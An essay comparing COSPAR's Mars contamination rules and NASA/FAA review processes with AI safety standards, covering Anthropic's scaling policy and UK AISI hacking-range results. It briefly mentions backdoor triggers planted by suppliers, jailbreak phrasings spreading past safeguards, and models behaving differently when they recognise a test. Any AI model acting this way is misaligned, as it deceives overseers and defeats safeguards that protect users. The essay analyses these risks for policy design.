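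COSPAR moved in the opposite direction in 1984, from an argument about each mission to fixed categories. This was possible because there are only a few kinds of target and they change slowly. AI abilities change so quickly that a list of tests may be obsolete within a year, so Anthropic has a real reason to prefer arguments. But Anthropic also recognises that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and it would like outside bodies to judge the arguments. Until they do, Anthropic's system has the main defect of the old contamination formula, which is that the operator supplies the uncertain inputs. The system also lacks a numerical target like COSPAR's.

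*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, anticipated that some readers would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. Space agencies can also depart from COSPAR's policy, but they can't rewrite it on their own.

AI standards could combine categories with case-specific arguments, as COSPAR does. The category would set the minimum safeguards and the kind of evidence required, and the developer would argue the details within those limits. A Mars lander's team, for example, must count microbes but can present its own analysis of the contamination risk.

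### Sorting a model before it exists

A planner can work out a spacecraft's category before it is built, because the proposal states the destination and type of mission. An AI model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists, and by the time the tests are finished, someone could steal the model or the company's own staff could misuse it. If the developer already relies on the model for research, a model with bad aims could also do damage before its release.

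The amount of computation is the easiest thing to know before training, because the developer has to reserve the chips. The AI Act relies on this when it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished. The developer also knows roughly what it intends to use the model for. But it has to forecast the model's abilities from earlier models, and the forecast is least reliable for abilities that no earlier model had.

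Anthropic's framework allows a forecast to trigger one of its thresholds. The company considers the threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it can "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In this second case, automated research must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

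On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing its decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its general pace of progress, not on how its current models had performed. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in a safety report that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

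There was good reason not to wait for proof of an acceleration, since benchmarks reveal a speedup only after researchers have done the work that caused it. Anthropic had warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in early November it added that this had already happened. A threshold based only on observed acceleration would be like reading Article IX to count only a proven infestation as contamination.

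Even the observed evidence was close to the threshold. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in a private version of the company's August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

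The forecast behind the November decision is much harder to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers speed up. By contrast, anyone who doubts the calculation for Ganymede can read it in a journal and redo it. Anthropic also made its announcement in a prospectus, where news of faster research can attract investors as well as warn them, although a company can be sued for misleading statements there.

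A COSPAR category also leads directly to a list of precautions. Anthropic's framework includes plans for this threshold, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The plans also include ambitious security research and risk reports that outsiders review. But the framework recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone, and in the November filing the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

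Before a model is trained, an AI standard could assign it a provisional category by forecasting its abilities from the planned amount of computation and the abilities of the strongest comparable model. If the forecast is uncertain, the standard could place the model in the strict category, and the developer could apply for a lighter one once tests were complete. An outside evaluator would need to see the forecast and publish it after a fixed delay, when it would be less useful to competitors and people could compare it with the model's actual abilities.

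The standard would also need a rule for models that turn out to be in the wrong category. COSPAR has one for samples brought back to Earth. If new evidence changes a return from unrestricted to restricted while the spacecraft is in flight, and the mission can't ensure a safe return, it must abandon the sample. A developer can similarly switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has published, so the final decision on the category has to come before publication.

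## Fixing a limit that can be counted

Engineers know a Mars lander's category years before launch, but "Category IV" alone doesn't specify how clean the lander must be. Benardini and colleagues at NASA give an example of how engineers put the treaty duty into practice. The duty to avoid "harmful contamination" becomes a limit of 500,000 bacterial spores on an ordinary lander, and engineers bake a rover's wiring at 150°C for 25 hours to stay under that limit.

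The spore limit is the first step in that chain that anyone can count. COSPAR sets four limits for landers on Mars:

| Limit | What it covers | Which landers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 spores per square metre, on average | exposed surfaces | all |
| 300,000 spores | all exposed surfaces together | all |
| 500,000 spores | exposed surfaces, joints between parts, and the inside of materials | all |
| 30 spores | exposed surfaces of the whole lander, or of the parts that touch the sample or special region | those that look for living organisms or enter special regions |

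The numbers come from NASA's two Viking landers. Nobody has tested how many microbes Mars can tolerate.

### The Viking baseline

NASA first cleaned each Viking lander, which reduced the spores on its surfaces to 300,000, at an average of 300 or fewer per square metre. It then heated the lander, which cut the total to 30.

In 1992, the National Research Council used these two stages as benchmarks in its advice to NASA on new Mars landers. A lander with no instruments for finding life would have to be as clean as Viking before heating, and one with such instruments as clean as Viking after heating. COSPAR accepted the advice and split its lander category into IVa and IVb. As late as 2003, its policy gave no figure for either limit, only Viking's "pre-sterilization" and "post-sterilization" levels.

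The two levels differ because the landers could spoil different things. A few bacteria on a lander don't affect its camera, so a lander that isn't looking for life only has to be clean enough not to ruin later searches for it. An instrument that looks for living organisms might detect bacteria from its own spacecraft, so its lander has to be cleaner. COSPAR extended the stricter level to special regions in 2002 out of concern that a microbe might multiply there. A limit designed to prevent false detections may not be low enough to prevent this, since one microbe in the right place could start a population.

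COSPAR's own note instead attributes the IVa numbers to a probability-based approach that aimed at a 1 in 10,000 chance of suitable growth conditions on Mars. The two accounts are partly compatible. NASA needed the heat treatment to keep Viking within its allowed probability of contamination, but COSPAR doesn't require that treatment for a IVa lander. The IVa limit therefore relies on the later, lower estimates of the growth probability.

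Engineers knew they could meet the Viking baseline because NASA already had, and nobody needed to agree on a growth probability first. An AI standard could likewise use as its baseline a model that the public has used widely for two years, and require extra safeguards for any new model that does better on a set of dangerous tasks. Evaluators would give both models the same tests and would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. However, the older model may be doing harm that nobody has noticed. The Viking baseline has the same weakness, because nobody has gone back to a Viking landing site to look for contamination.

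### How technicians count spores

COSPAR defines a spore by what happens to it in a laboratory. It is any microorganism that survives the heating in the third step below and then grows in the fourth:

1. A technician rubs a damp, sterile swab over a small patch of the spacecraft, or a sterile wipe over a larger area.
2. The technician shakes the swab or wipe in sterile liquid to release the microbes.
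3. The laboratory heats the liquid to 80°C for 15 minutes. This kills most active cells but spares true spores, a dormant form that some bacteria take when conditions are bad.
4. The laboratory mixes the liquid with tryptic soy agar, a nutrient jelly, and keeps the dish at 32°C for 72 hours.
5. A technician counts the visible colonies, treats each as the offspring of one spore, and scales the number up to the whole surface.

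Suppose technicians sample 2 of a lander's 800 square metres of surface and find 40 colonies. They estimate 20 spores per square metre, or 16,000 in all, so the lander is well below both surface limits.

The count serves as a warning during assembly, when workers can still remove a dirty part and clean it again. It is also the evidence NASA's planetary protection officer relies on before launch.

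Engineers can't swab the inside of a circuit board or a block of foam, so NASA assigns each kind of material a standard spore density, which they multiply by the volume. Part of the total of 500,000 is therefore calculated from standard densities instead of measured. The National Academies pointed out in 2006 that these densities came from data collected before Viking and might not suit materials made four decades later.

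COSPAR specifies the temperature and the agar but leaves most of the method to others. *NASA Planetary Protection Handbook* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces part of NASA's guide, which says that COSPAR purposely does not define specific practices. NASA defines them for its own and its partners' missions in a technical standard and a handbook. A project team that wants a lower count can clean more, but it can't switch to an agar on which fewer bacteria grow. It may propose a different assay if it can show that the assay works, though in 2006 NASA had no standard process for certifying one.

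### Thirty spores that nobody counts

A limit of 30 is too low to check by swabbing. If a lander had 1,000 square metres of surface and exactly 30 spores scattered over it at random, technicians who sampled a tenth of the surface would expect to find three. They would find none about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰), so even a clean result from 100 square metres would only just show that the lander met the limit. If three colonies did grow, they could easily have come from someone's clothing.

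COSPAR lets a mission calculate the final number instead of counting it. The team first shows by ordinary counting that the lander meets the IVa limits, then applies a treatment that reduces living organisms at least 10,000-fold. Dividing the 300,000 spores allowed under IVa by 10,000 gives 30. According to the National Academies, NASA did not require a count of surface spores after the treatment.

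In 2006 dry heat was the only treatment that NASA had certified. Laboratories measure its D-value, the time a given temperature takes to kill 90 per cent of a population of spores. Four such periods give the required reduction, from 300,000 spores to 30,000, then 3,000, 300 and finally 30.

The calculation assumes that every spore is about equally easy to kill. If one spore in 10,000 hardly responded to heat, about 30 of the original 300,000 would survive however long the oven ran. COSPAR says its limit takes such hardy organisms into account. The calculation also assumes that nothing dirty touches the sterilised parts afterwards.

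In practice, the limit prescribes a treatment as much as a result. A very clean lander that started with 30,000 spores would reach 30 after only a thousandfold reduction, but COSPAR's note still assumes a 10,000-fold one. Life-detection missions have some flexibility, since they may follow a level based on the sensitivity of their own experiments instead of the limit of 30. The 2003 policy required the stricter of the two, but the 2026 policy omits that condition. Read literally, the 2026 policy would let a mission with an insensitive instrument carry more than 30 spores.

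AI developers make a similar inference when they measure what a model can do without safeguards and then argue that the safeguards reduce the danger by some factor. The factor is harder to certify for a model than for an oven, because people who want to misuse a model can try thousands of phrasings and share the ones that work. A safeguard that blocked all but one harmful request in 10,000 during testing could fail most of the time once a successful phrasing spread. An AI standard could accept a tested reduction factor, but the acceptance should lapse whenever somebody finds a way around the safeguard, until the developer has fixed the safeguard and evaluators have tested it again.

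### Large spacecraft

A lander with 300 spores on every square metre uses up the surface total of 300,000 at exactly 1,000 square metres. Above that size, the total forces the average down:

| Surface area | Spores allowed at 300 per m² | Spores allowed by the surface total | Average the lander must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m² | 30,000 | 300,000 | 300 per m² |
| 1,000 m² | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300 per m² |
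| 1,500 m² | 450,000 | 300,000 | 200 per m² |
| 3,000 m² | 900,000 | 300,000 | 100 per m² |
| 10,000 m² | 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 30 per m² |

The overall limit of 500,000 spores also becomes harder to meet as landers get larger. A lander that uses its whole surface allowance has 200,000 spores left for joints and the inside of materials. If NASA assigned a certain plastic ten spores per cubic centimetre, 20 litres of it would use up the rest. A larger lander contains more plastic, and wiping the outside doesn't remove the spores inside.

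Benardini and colleagues told COSPAR's panel in January 2026 that the present requirements are "not sufficient" for robotic craft with more than 1,500 square metres of surface, crewed missions, or missions that use Martian resources such as ice. A crew makes the problem much worse because people constantly shed microbes and can't be sterilised with heat.

A cap on the total makes sense if the danger depends on how many microbes reach Mars. But COSPAR applies the cap to each spacecraft. Two landers of 1,000 square metres each may together carry 600,000 spores on their surfaces, while one lander of 2,000 square metres may carry only 300,000. An agency could double its allowance by splitting its cargo between two landers, without making Mars any safer.

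On 29 September 2026, the panel endorsed an alternative to the spore limits, and the proposal then went to COSPAR's Bureau for approval. Missions could use a model of how contamination spreads to show that the probability of contamination is no more than 1 in 10,000 over 50 years, as Cowing (2026) reports in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*. Missions that prefer the spore limits could still use them. The alternative would free large spacecraft from the cap, but their engineers would again have to estimate how likely microbes are to grow, as in the old contamination formula.

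An AI standard needs to limit both the failure rate of a model's safeguards, which is like spore density, and the number of failures, which is like the total spore count. If safeguards fail for one harmful request in 10,000, then 100,000 such requests produce ten failures, and 100 million produce 10,000. A standard that capped only the rate would let the number of failures grow with the number of users, while one that capped only the number would let a small developer release a model with hardly any safeguards.

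### What the spore count misses

Many living microbes never form a colony in a laboratory. The National Academies reported in 2006 that culturing misses as many as 99 per cent of the microbes in a population. If that were true of the heat-resistant microbes on a lander, a count of 300,000 would correspond to 30 million. The ratio on a real spacecraft may well differ, because a clean room has an unusual mix of microbes. But the National Academies' committee expected the assay to miss most of the heat-resistant organisms on board, as well as the many others that the heating step kills by design.

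The laboratory dish is also very different from Mars, since it is warm, full of food and surrounded by ordinary air. The average temperature at the Martian surface is about −63°C, according to the National Academies' *Considerations for Reducing Bioburden Requirements* (2021), and the thin air contains too little oxygen for any known organism that needs it. Growth on the dish shows only that bacteria do well in conditions Mars lacks. Microbes that get their energy from minerals and their carbon from carbon dioxide, or that grow slowly in the cold, may have a better chance on Mars, but they are unlikely to form a colony on rich agar within 72 hours.

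One such mismatch involves *Deinococcus*, a genus of bacteria that tolerates drying and radiation extremely well. Biologists found one species on a clean-room floor at NASA's Kennedy Space Center. The National Academies estimate that similar bacteria, frozen and dry in the top 10 centimetres of Martian soil, could survive for about half a million years. But *Deinococcus* does not form spores, so the heating step probably kills it before anyone can count it.

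COSPAR chose spores because they survive harsh conditions and resist sterilisation by dry heat. This makes them a good test of whether sterilisation worked, since a treatment that kills spores will kill nearly everything weaker. They are a poorer guide to the danger a spacecraft poses to Mars, which depends on whether anything aboard could grow there. A lander carrying 1,000 spores of a common soil bacterium could pose less risk than one carrying a single cell of a species able to grow on Mars.

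### Why COSPAR still counts spores

The National Academies recommended in 2006 that NASA stop relying on spore counts. They suggested rapid chemical tests, including one for ATP, a molecule that living cells use to carry energy. Genetic methods would then identify which microbes might be able to grow on Mars. The *Introduction* (2021) to the National Academies' later review of the Mars limits says NASA was supposed to complete the change for missions launched from 2016. In 2026 COSPAR still defined every Mars limit in spores.

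For the 2021 review, NASA asked only where on Mars a mission could safely land with looser limits. Amanda Hendrix of the Planetary Science Institute, who presented the findings, said NASA had not asked the committee how far to loosen them. "What's the spore count on that — we didn't go there," she said in a talk covered by SpacePolicyOnline's *National Academies: Planetary Protection Constraints on Robotic Mars Exploration Can Be Relaxed*. The committee still wanted some cleaning before launch, and it offered a risk-management approach as an alternative to fixed limits.

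The review also gives a biological reason to worry less about the microbes the count misses. Harmful contamination comes mainly from microbes that multiply, and the committee thought nothing from Earth was likely to multiply on the cold, dry surface of Mars. It estimated that ultraviolet light kills exposed microbes there within one or two Martian days. If 300,000 microbes would all fail to grow, so would 30 million. This argument holds for most of the planet but fails where wind or water could carry a buried or sheltered microbe to a habitable place. The undercount therefore matters most in special regions, where COSPAR relies on the figure of 30.

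There are probably practical reasons too. An ATP reading doesn't convert neatly into spores, so a new test would need a new limit, and COSPAR couldn't base it on the Viking landers because their ATP levels aren't known. Agencies could also no longer compare a new spacecraft with fifty years of earlier ones. Benardini and colleagues list "evolving past spores" among the next steps for NASA, twenty years after the National Academies first called for it.

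An AI standard could avoid some of this delay by requiring evaluators to run any proposed new test alongside the old one for a while, so that they could convert a limit on one into a limit on the other. The spore assay has lasted partly because nobody had to do this. AI evaluators may have to, since their tests stop being useful within months.

### Hacking tests as an assay

The AI counterpart of the spore assay is the capability evaluation. Some of the most detailed public results come from hacking tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs "cyber ranges". AISI describes these as simulated networks of computers, services and weaknesses that experts arrange into a chain of attacks. A model starts with access to the network and tries to take it over without human help.

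One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The result depends on how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and how many attempts the evaluators allow. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. If a model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, an evaluator who runs it three times has about a one in three chance (0.7³) of seeing only failures and might report that it can't do the task. With ten attempts, that chance falls to about 3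 per cent.

When biologists count microbes, a dish left for three weeks might show colonies that a dish left for three days does not. COSPAR's 72-hour incubation period is arbitrary, but every laboratory uses it, so their counts are comparable. An AI standard would likewise have to fix the token budget, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. Otherwise a developer could get a reassuring result by testing less.

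A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a second range built around industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not show the model was weak at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching them. A month later, a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

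Other features of the ranges make the models look more dangerous than they are. The April ranges had no human defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Culturing errs in a known direction, usually undercounting microbes, but a hacking test can overstate or understate the danger. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

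### Who designs the test

No international body defines a hacking test as precisely as COSPAR defines a spore. AISI and private evaluators each design their own tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" tasks and none of the "Elite" ones in a set of challenges that involves finding unknown flaws in real products. The same model solved AISI's hardest range in every run that finished. Both results may be right, because the tasks are different. But if a regulator wrote a rule about models that can "solve the hardest cyber tests", whether it covered GPT-6 Astra would depend on which laboratory's tests were used.

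Governments have begun to share the work of testing models. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It included results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. Two governments have agreed on how to test one model, which is still far from a common assay, but COSPAR's first limits also began with a small group.

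### A range that lasted one round

After April, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the model to find, and it followed many practices that security experts recommend.

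The range did not survive its first use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in every time they completed a run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The details come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
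| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the models somewhat. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results, like a spore count taken before heat treatment, don't show what a member of the public could do with the released models.

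AISI has had trouble predicting how long its tests will last. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the leading models of the spring then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. If cyber abilities doubled every 4.7 months, they would double in the time it took to build Zero Energy. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July models were outpacing private benchmarks as well, just before an American deadline of 1 August for new testing standards.

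Once two models succeed every time, their success rates can't show which is more dangerous. A spore count has no such ceiling, because a dirtier lander always produces a higher number. Time and cost are more like spore counts in this respect. Both Astra models had a perfect record on Zero Energy, but the newer one needed little more than a third of the time and about 40 per cent of the money. A standard could set its limit in dollars, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model that can break into a hardened network for less than $10,000. That limit could still distinguish between models after every leading model had solved the range, although evaluators would have to adjust it as computing became cheaper.

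The limit should also be separate from any particular test. COSPAR sets the number of spores, and NASA decides how its technicians take the samples. Similarly, an AI standard could define the dangerous ability in general terms, such as taking over a well-defended company network without help, and let a technical body replace the test when it becomes too easy for models. The body would need to have the next cyber range ready before models solved the current one, and to run a few older models on both to compare their difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are useful because they show how much harder that range is than one the model can solve.

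## Approving missions and binding agencies and companies

A spore limit affects a mission only if somebody can stop the launch when the spacecraft exceeds it, and COSPAR can't. The National Academies call its documents "persuasive", but they bind a mission only when somebody with authority over it adopts them, for example in an agency's orders to its staff, in a contract or as a condition of a launch licence.

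### NASA's chain of documents

NASA puts the policy into effect through several documents. *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (NPR 8715.24, 2021) sets out who must do what and at which stage of a project. *Implementing Planetary Protection Requirements for Space Flight* (NASA-STD-8719.27, 2022) is a technical standard that contains the limits and methods. A handbook adds non-binding advice.

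NASA employees must follow NPR 8715.24, which accepts COSPAR's policy as a way to show compliance with the treaty. It also defines "harmful contamination", a term left undefined in both the treaty and COSPAR's glossary. NASA's definition covers unwanted material that spoils research into how life began and the chemistry that came before it, or that harms people or the Earth's biosphere.

Many of the people who build NASA's spacecraft are not NASA employees. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, built the Perseverance rover, and a university runs the laboratory under a contract with NASA. NPR 8715.24 and the technical standard apply to the laboratory and other contractors only to the extent specified in their contracts, so their duty to count spores comes from a contract clause.

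NASA can also influence missions it doesn't own. It may lend them hardware or relay their signals through its deep-space antennas if the recipient makes "reasonable efforts" to follow measures generally consistent with COSPAR's policy or NASA's own practice. A company has a strong reason to agree if it needs those antennas to reach its Mars lander, but not if it has its own.

An agency can also withdraw its own orders. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) lists NASA's instruction on crewed missions to Mars as cancelled. NPR 8715.24 was due to expire on 24 September 2026, and that month NASA's administrator ordered a review of all the agency's planetary protection requirements, in a directive reproduced in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026). AI companies can rewrite their safety frameworks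 just as freely. But the United States would still have its duty under Article IX if NASA cancelled every planetary protection document, whereas a company that drops a voluntary promise may have no duty left.

### How NASA reviews a Mars lander

When NASA plans an ordinary Mars lander, the head of the sponsoring mission directorate assigns its planetary protection category. Other officials must agree, including the planetary protection officer and the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance (the safety chief), who oversees the officer and advises NASA's Administrator.

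| Step | What the project provides | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary category | target, route, hardware and plan for the end of the mission | planetary protection officer |
| Final category | the same information, updated | safety chief |
| Requirements document | the limits and accepted methods for this mission | safety chief |
| Implementation plan | how the team will clean the lander and count spores | planetary protection officer |
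| Pre-launch report | evidence that the team followed the plan | safety chief |

The safety chief acts on the officer's recommendation. The category request must cover any other world the spacecraft will pass and any secondary payload with its own engine. If the route changes after NASA sets the final category, the project must apply again.

While engineers build the lander, the project's technicians count spores, and the officer's staff take their own samples from the spacecraft and clean rooms. The officer can therefore compare the project's figures with independent ones before recommending that the safety chief accept the pre-launch report. The project must give the officer's staff access and report anything unexpected to them, and the officer decides which events to investigate.

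If an official refuses to agree, the project can change its plans or request relief from the requirement under NASA's general safety rules. It must raise unresolved departures from the requirements at its key decision points, where senior managers decide whether it may continue. Under this procedure, everyone who can stop the lander works for NASA, including the Administrator, who probably wants it to fly. Other federal authorities are involved only in a restricted sample return, when they help decide whether the sample may land.

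In 2017 NASA moved its planetary protection office from the science directorate to the safety organisation, according to the *NASA Planetary Protection Handbook*. The planetary protection officer no longer answers to the directorate that sponsors most of the missions, but still maintains NASA's policy, advises projects on how to comply and checks whether they have, a combination of duties that the National Academies criticised in 2018.

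OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar structure. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides whether to release a model, and the board can reverse the decision. The leadership can proceed without the safety group's agreement, whereas a NASA project needs the safety chief's agreement or formal relief. An AI standard could require a company to get its safety officer's agreement or formal relief before releasing a model, and to give that officer the staff to run tests independently of the team that built it.

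Approval before launch also has to account for the operator losing control of the spacecraft. On 6 December 2025 NASA lost contact with MAVEN, an orbiter at Mars. Benardini and colleagues note that MAVEN complies with COSPAR's policy by being clean enough rather than by being unlikely to hit the planet. It will therefore still comply if NASA never regains control and it eventually falls. AI approvals could similarly distinguish between safeguards that depend on the developer's control and those that don't. For example, a filter on the developer's servers can't restrict a copy of the model that someone runs from stolen weights.

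### Europe, Japan, China and India

The European equivalent of NASA's standard is *Space sustainability* (ECSS-U-ST-20C), issued in August 2019 by ECSS, a body that writes common standards for European space projects (ECSS, 2019). It assigns separate roles to COSPAR, the customer and the supplier. The customer, often the European Space Agency, makes the standard binding by putting it in the contract. Projects can tailor the requirements to their circumstances, so two missions under the same standard may have different duties.

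ECSS (2018) coordinated a draft with the existing ESA and NASA standards so that the same paperwork and reviews would serve both partners in a joint mission. Under NASA's procedure, the lead agency is responsible for the category and for showing compliance. Without coordination, a European instrument on an American lander might have to pass two reviews with different forms, or each agency might assume that the other had checked it.

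In Japan, the space agency JAXA is responsible for planetary protection. Like NASA, it separates writing the rules from running the missions. According to *Regulating Biological Contamination at the Final Frontier* (Harris, 2023), JAXA's safety department writes the standards, its space science institute proposes and runs the missions, and it has a separate Planetary Protection Review Board.

Less is public about China and India. Boccardo (2018), in *Planetary Protection Obligations of States Pursuant to the Space Treaties*, found it unclear which measures, if any, they had applied to their early missions, although the National Academies counted India's Mars orbiter among the missions that followed COSPAR's guidelines. Both countries' space agencies have members on COSPAR's Panel, which helps write the policy, but their membership doesn't show who inside either agency could hold up a launch.

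Some governments have written the treaty duty into national law. Austria's 2011 space law allows authorisation only if an activity causes no harmful contamination of celestial bodies. Boccardo observes that this repeats the wording of Article IX. The Austrian law gives a minister a clear power to refuse a private mission but no clearer guidance than the treaty on when to use it. An AI law that copied "severe" or "systemic" from an international text would have the same weakness unless it also named a technical standard.

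### What an American launch licence covers

NASA isn't a regulator, so its procedure doesn't cover a private American lander that needs no help from the agency. But the FAA licenses the lander's launch. Under the eCFR regulation *Payload review and determination*, the FAA approves a payload only if its launch would not jeopardise public health and safety, property, national security, foreign policy interests or the "international obligations of the United States". The FAA consults the State Department about those obligations and can also consult NASA.

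If the State Department advised that a contaminated Mars lander would breach Article IX, the FAA could refuse to let it fly. But the regulation has no spore limit and doesn't mention COSPAR. In a September presentation, the FAA acknowledged that its rules list the information it needs but no criteria beyond the general grounds for refusal (FAA, 2019). It added that it might ask for more information on specific issues, including planetary protection. A company therefore can't tell from the rules how clean its lander must be.

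The review can still work for a company that cooperates. In April 2016 Moon Express asked the FAA to review a lander that would move across the Moon in short hops. The FAA approved the payload in July, according to its *Moon Express Payload Review Determination* (2016).

The larger gap in oversight comes after launch. An applicant must describe what the payload will do during its lifetime and state the point at which the launch company loses control of it. The FAA can therefore ask whether a lander will drill into Martian ice. If the answer is no and the lander's operator later decides to drill, the FAA has no licence covering the drilling to suspend. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the lander's radio, and the Commerce Department licenses private satellites that observe the Earth, but neither supervises drilling on Mars.

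Montgomery, who reads Article IX narrowly, thinks the FAA already goes too far. *No Tardigrades Here*, a post on her blog Ground Based Space Matters, objects that Congress gave the agency authority over launch and re-entry, not over what payloads do. Harris instead concludes from this gap in authority that the United States is arguably failing to supervise its companies as the treaty requires. Environmental law can require a study of the risk that a returned sample poses to the Earth, but Harris finds that it doesn't cover contamination of another world.

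According to Harris, the National Academies found in 2022 that many companies were confused about the government's authority, and that many thought the requirements were stricter than they are. Some industry representatives suggested that the government designate a regulator.

### Beresheet

A private mission to the Moon in 2019 showed how much these reviews depend on what applicants disclose. SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit, built a small lander called Beresheet with Israel Aerospace Industries. The FAA reviewed the payload, and SpaceX launched it from Florida that February. On 11 April its main engine failed during the descent, and it crashed.

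The spacecraft carried an archive from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit that wants to store copies of human knowledge beyond Earth. The archive was a stack of thin nickel discs engraved with millions of pages. The foundation had added human DNA and dried tardigrades in resin between the discs, and had stuck thousands more tardigrades to tape. Tardigrades are animals about half a millimetre long that can survive for years without water. In August, the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, revealed to reporters that the animals were on board and said that the foundation had not told SpaceIL.

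The tardigrades probably did no harm. They can't revive without liquid water, and COSPAR doesn't limit the number of organisms on a lunar lander. SpaceIL never had the chance to ask for permission to carry them, though it might well have got it.

Disclosure failed when the foundation did not tell SpaceIL about the animals sealed in resin. SpaceIL therefore could not inform SpaceX, the FAA or the Israeli government, which was responsible for the mission under Article VI. Sampling by an inspector might not have found the animals either, because the standard spore assay grows bacteria and would not detect an animal in resin.

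In March 2024 the FAA began to require "a complete manifest of all payload contents and compositions", including items the operator carries for someone else. The FAA's *Policy on Requiring Disclosure of Payload Contents* (2024) attributes the change to the growing number and complexity of payloads and doesn't mention Beresheet. An operator in SpaceIL's position now has a reason to ask every contributor for a list. A contributor could still lie, but the list would identify who had lied.

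NASA's rules for the Moon would not have required anyone to disclose the tardigrades. Its 2022 standard requires an inventory of deliberately carried organisms for missions in Categories III and IV, but lunar missions are in Category II. Missions to the Moon's poles must list the organic materials on board, but only those over one kilogram, and several thousand tardigrades weigh far less than a gram.

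AI products also contain parts from several suppliers. A company may adapt another firm's model, buy training data and connect tools that it didn't write. If a supplier has trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, the company's tests will probably miss it. An AI standard could require a manifest that names the original model, the data sources and the connected tools, and make each supplier answerable for its entry. The company would still have to test the finished product, since a supplier may not know about a defect in its part.

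### The Commerce Department's voluntary certificate

American politicians have tried for years to decide who should authorise new kinds of private activity in space. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) reports that the Obama administration chose the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, while Republicans in Congress preferred the Commerce Department. A bill favouring Commerce almost passed in 2018, and another attempt stalled in 2023.

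In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a process without waiting for Congress. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) acknowledges that lunar operations and several other activities "fall outside of the existing legislative authorities". Under the proposal, companies could apply for a voluntary certificate, which the FAA and FCC could accept in place of parts of their own reviews.

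The process starts from a presumption of approval. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagree, and may refuse only if:

- the applicant is unlikely to keep its commitments;
- the mission could harm national security;
- it could make the United States violate its international obligations or damage its foreign relations;
- it could create unacceptable dangers to safety.

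The ground concerning international obligations could cover Article IX, although the proposal doesn't name planetary protection. An agency that objects must explain in writing why the risk is "specific and compelling", why its proposed condition would work and why no less restrictive measure would be enough. "Generalized concerns" don't meet this standard. If the Secretary and the head of another department still disagree, the President decides.

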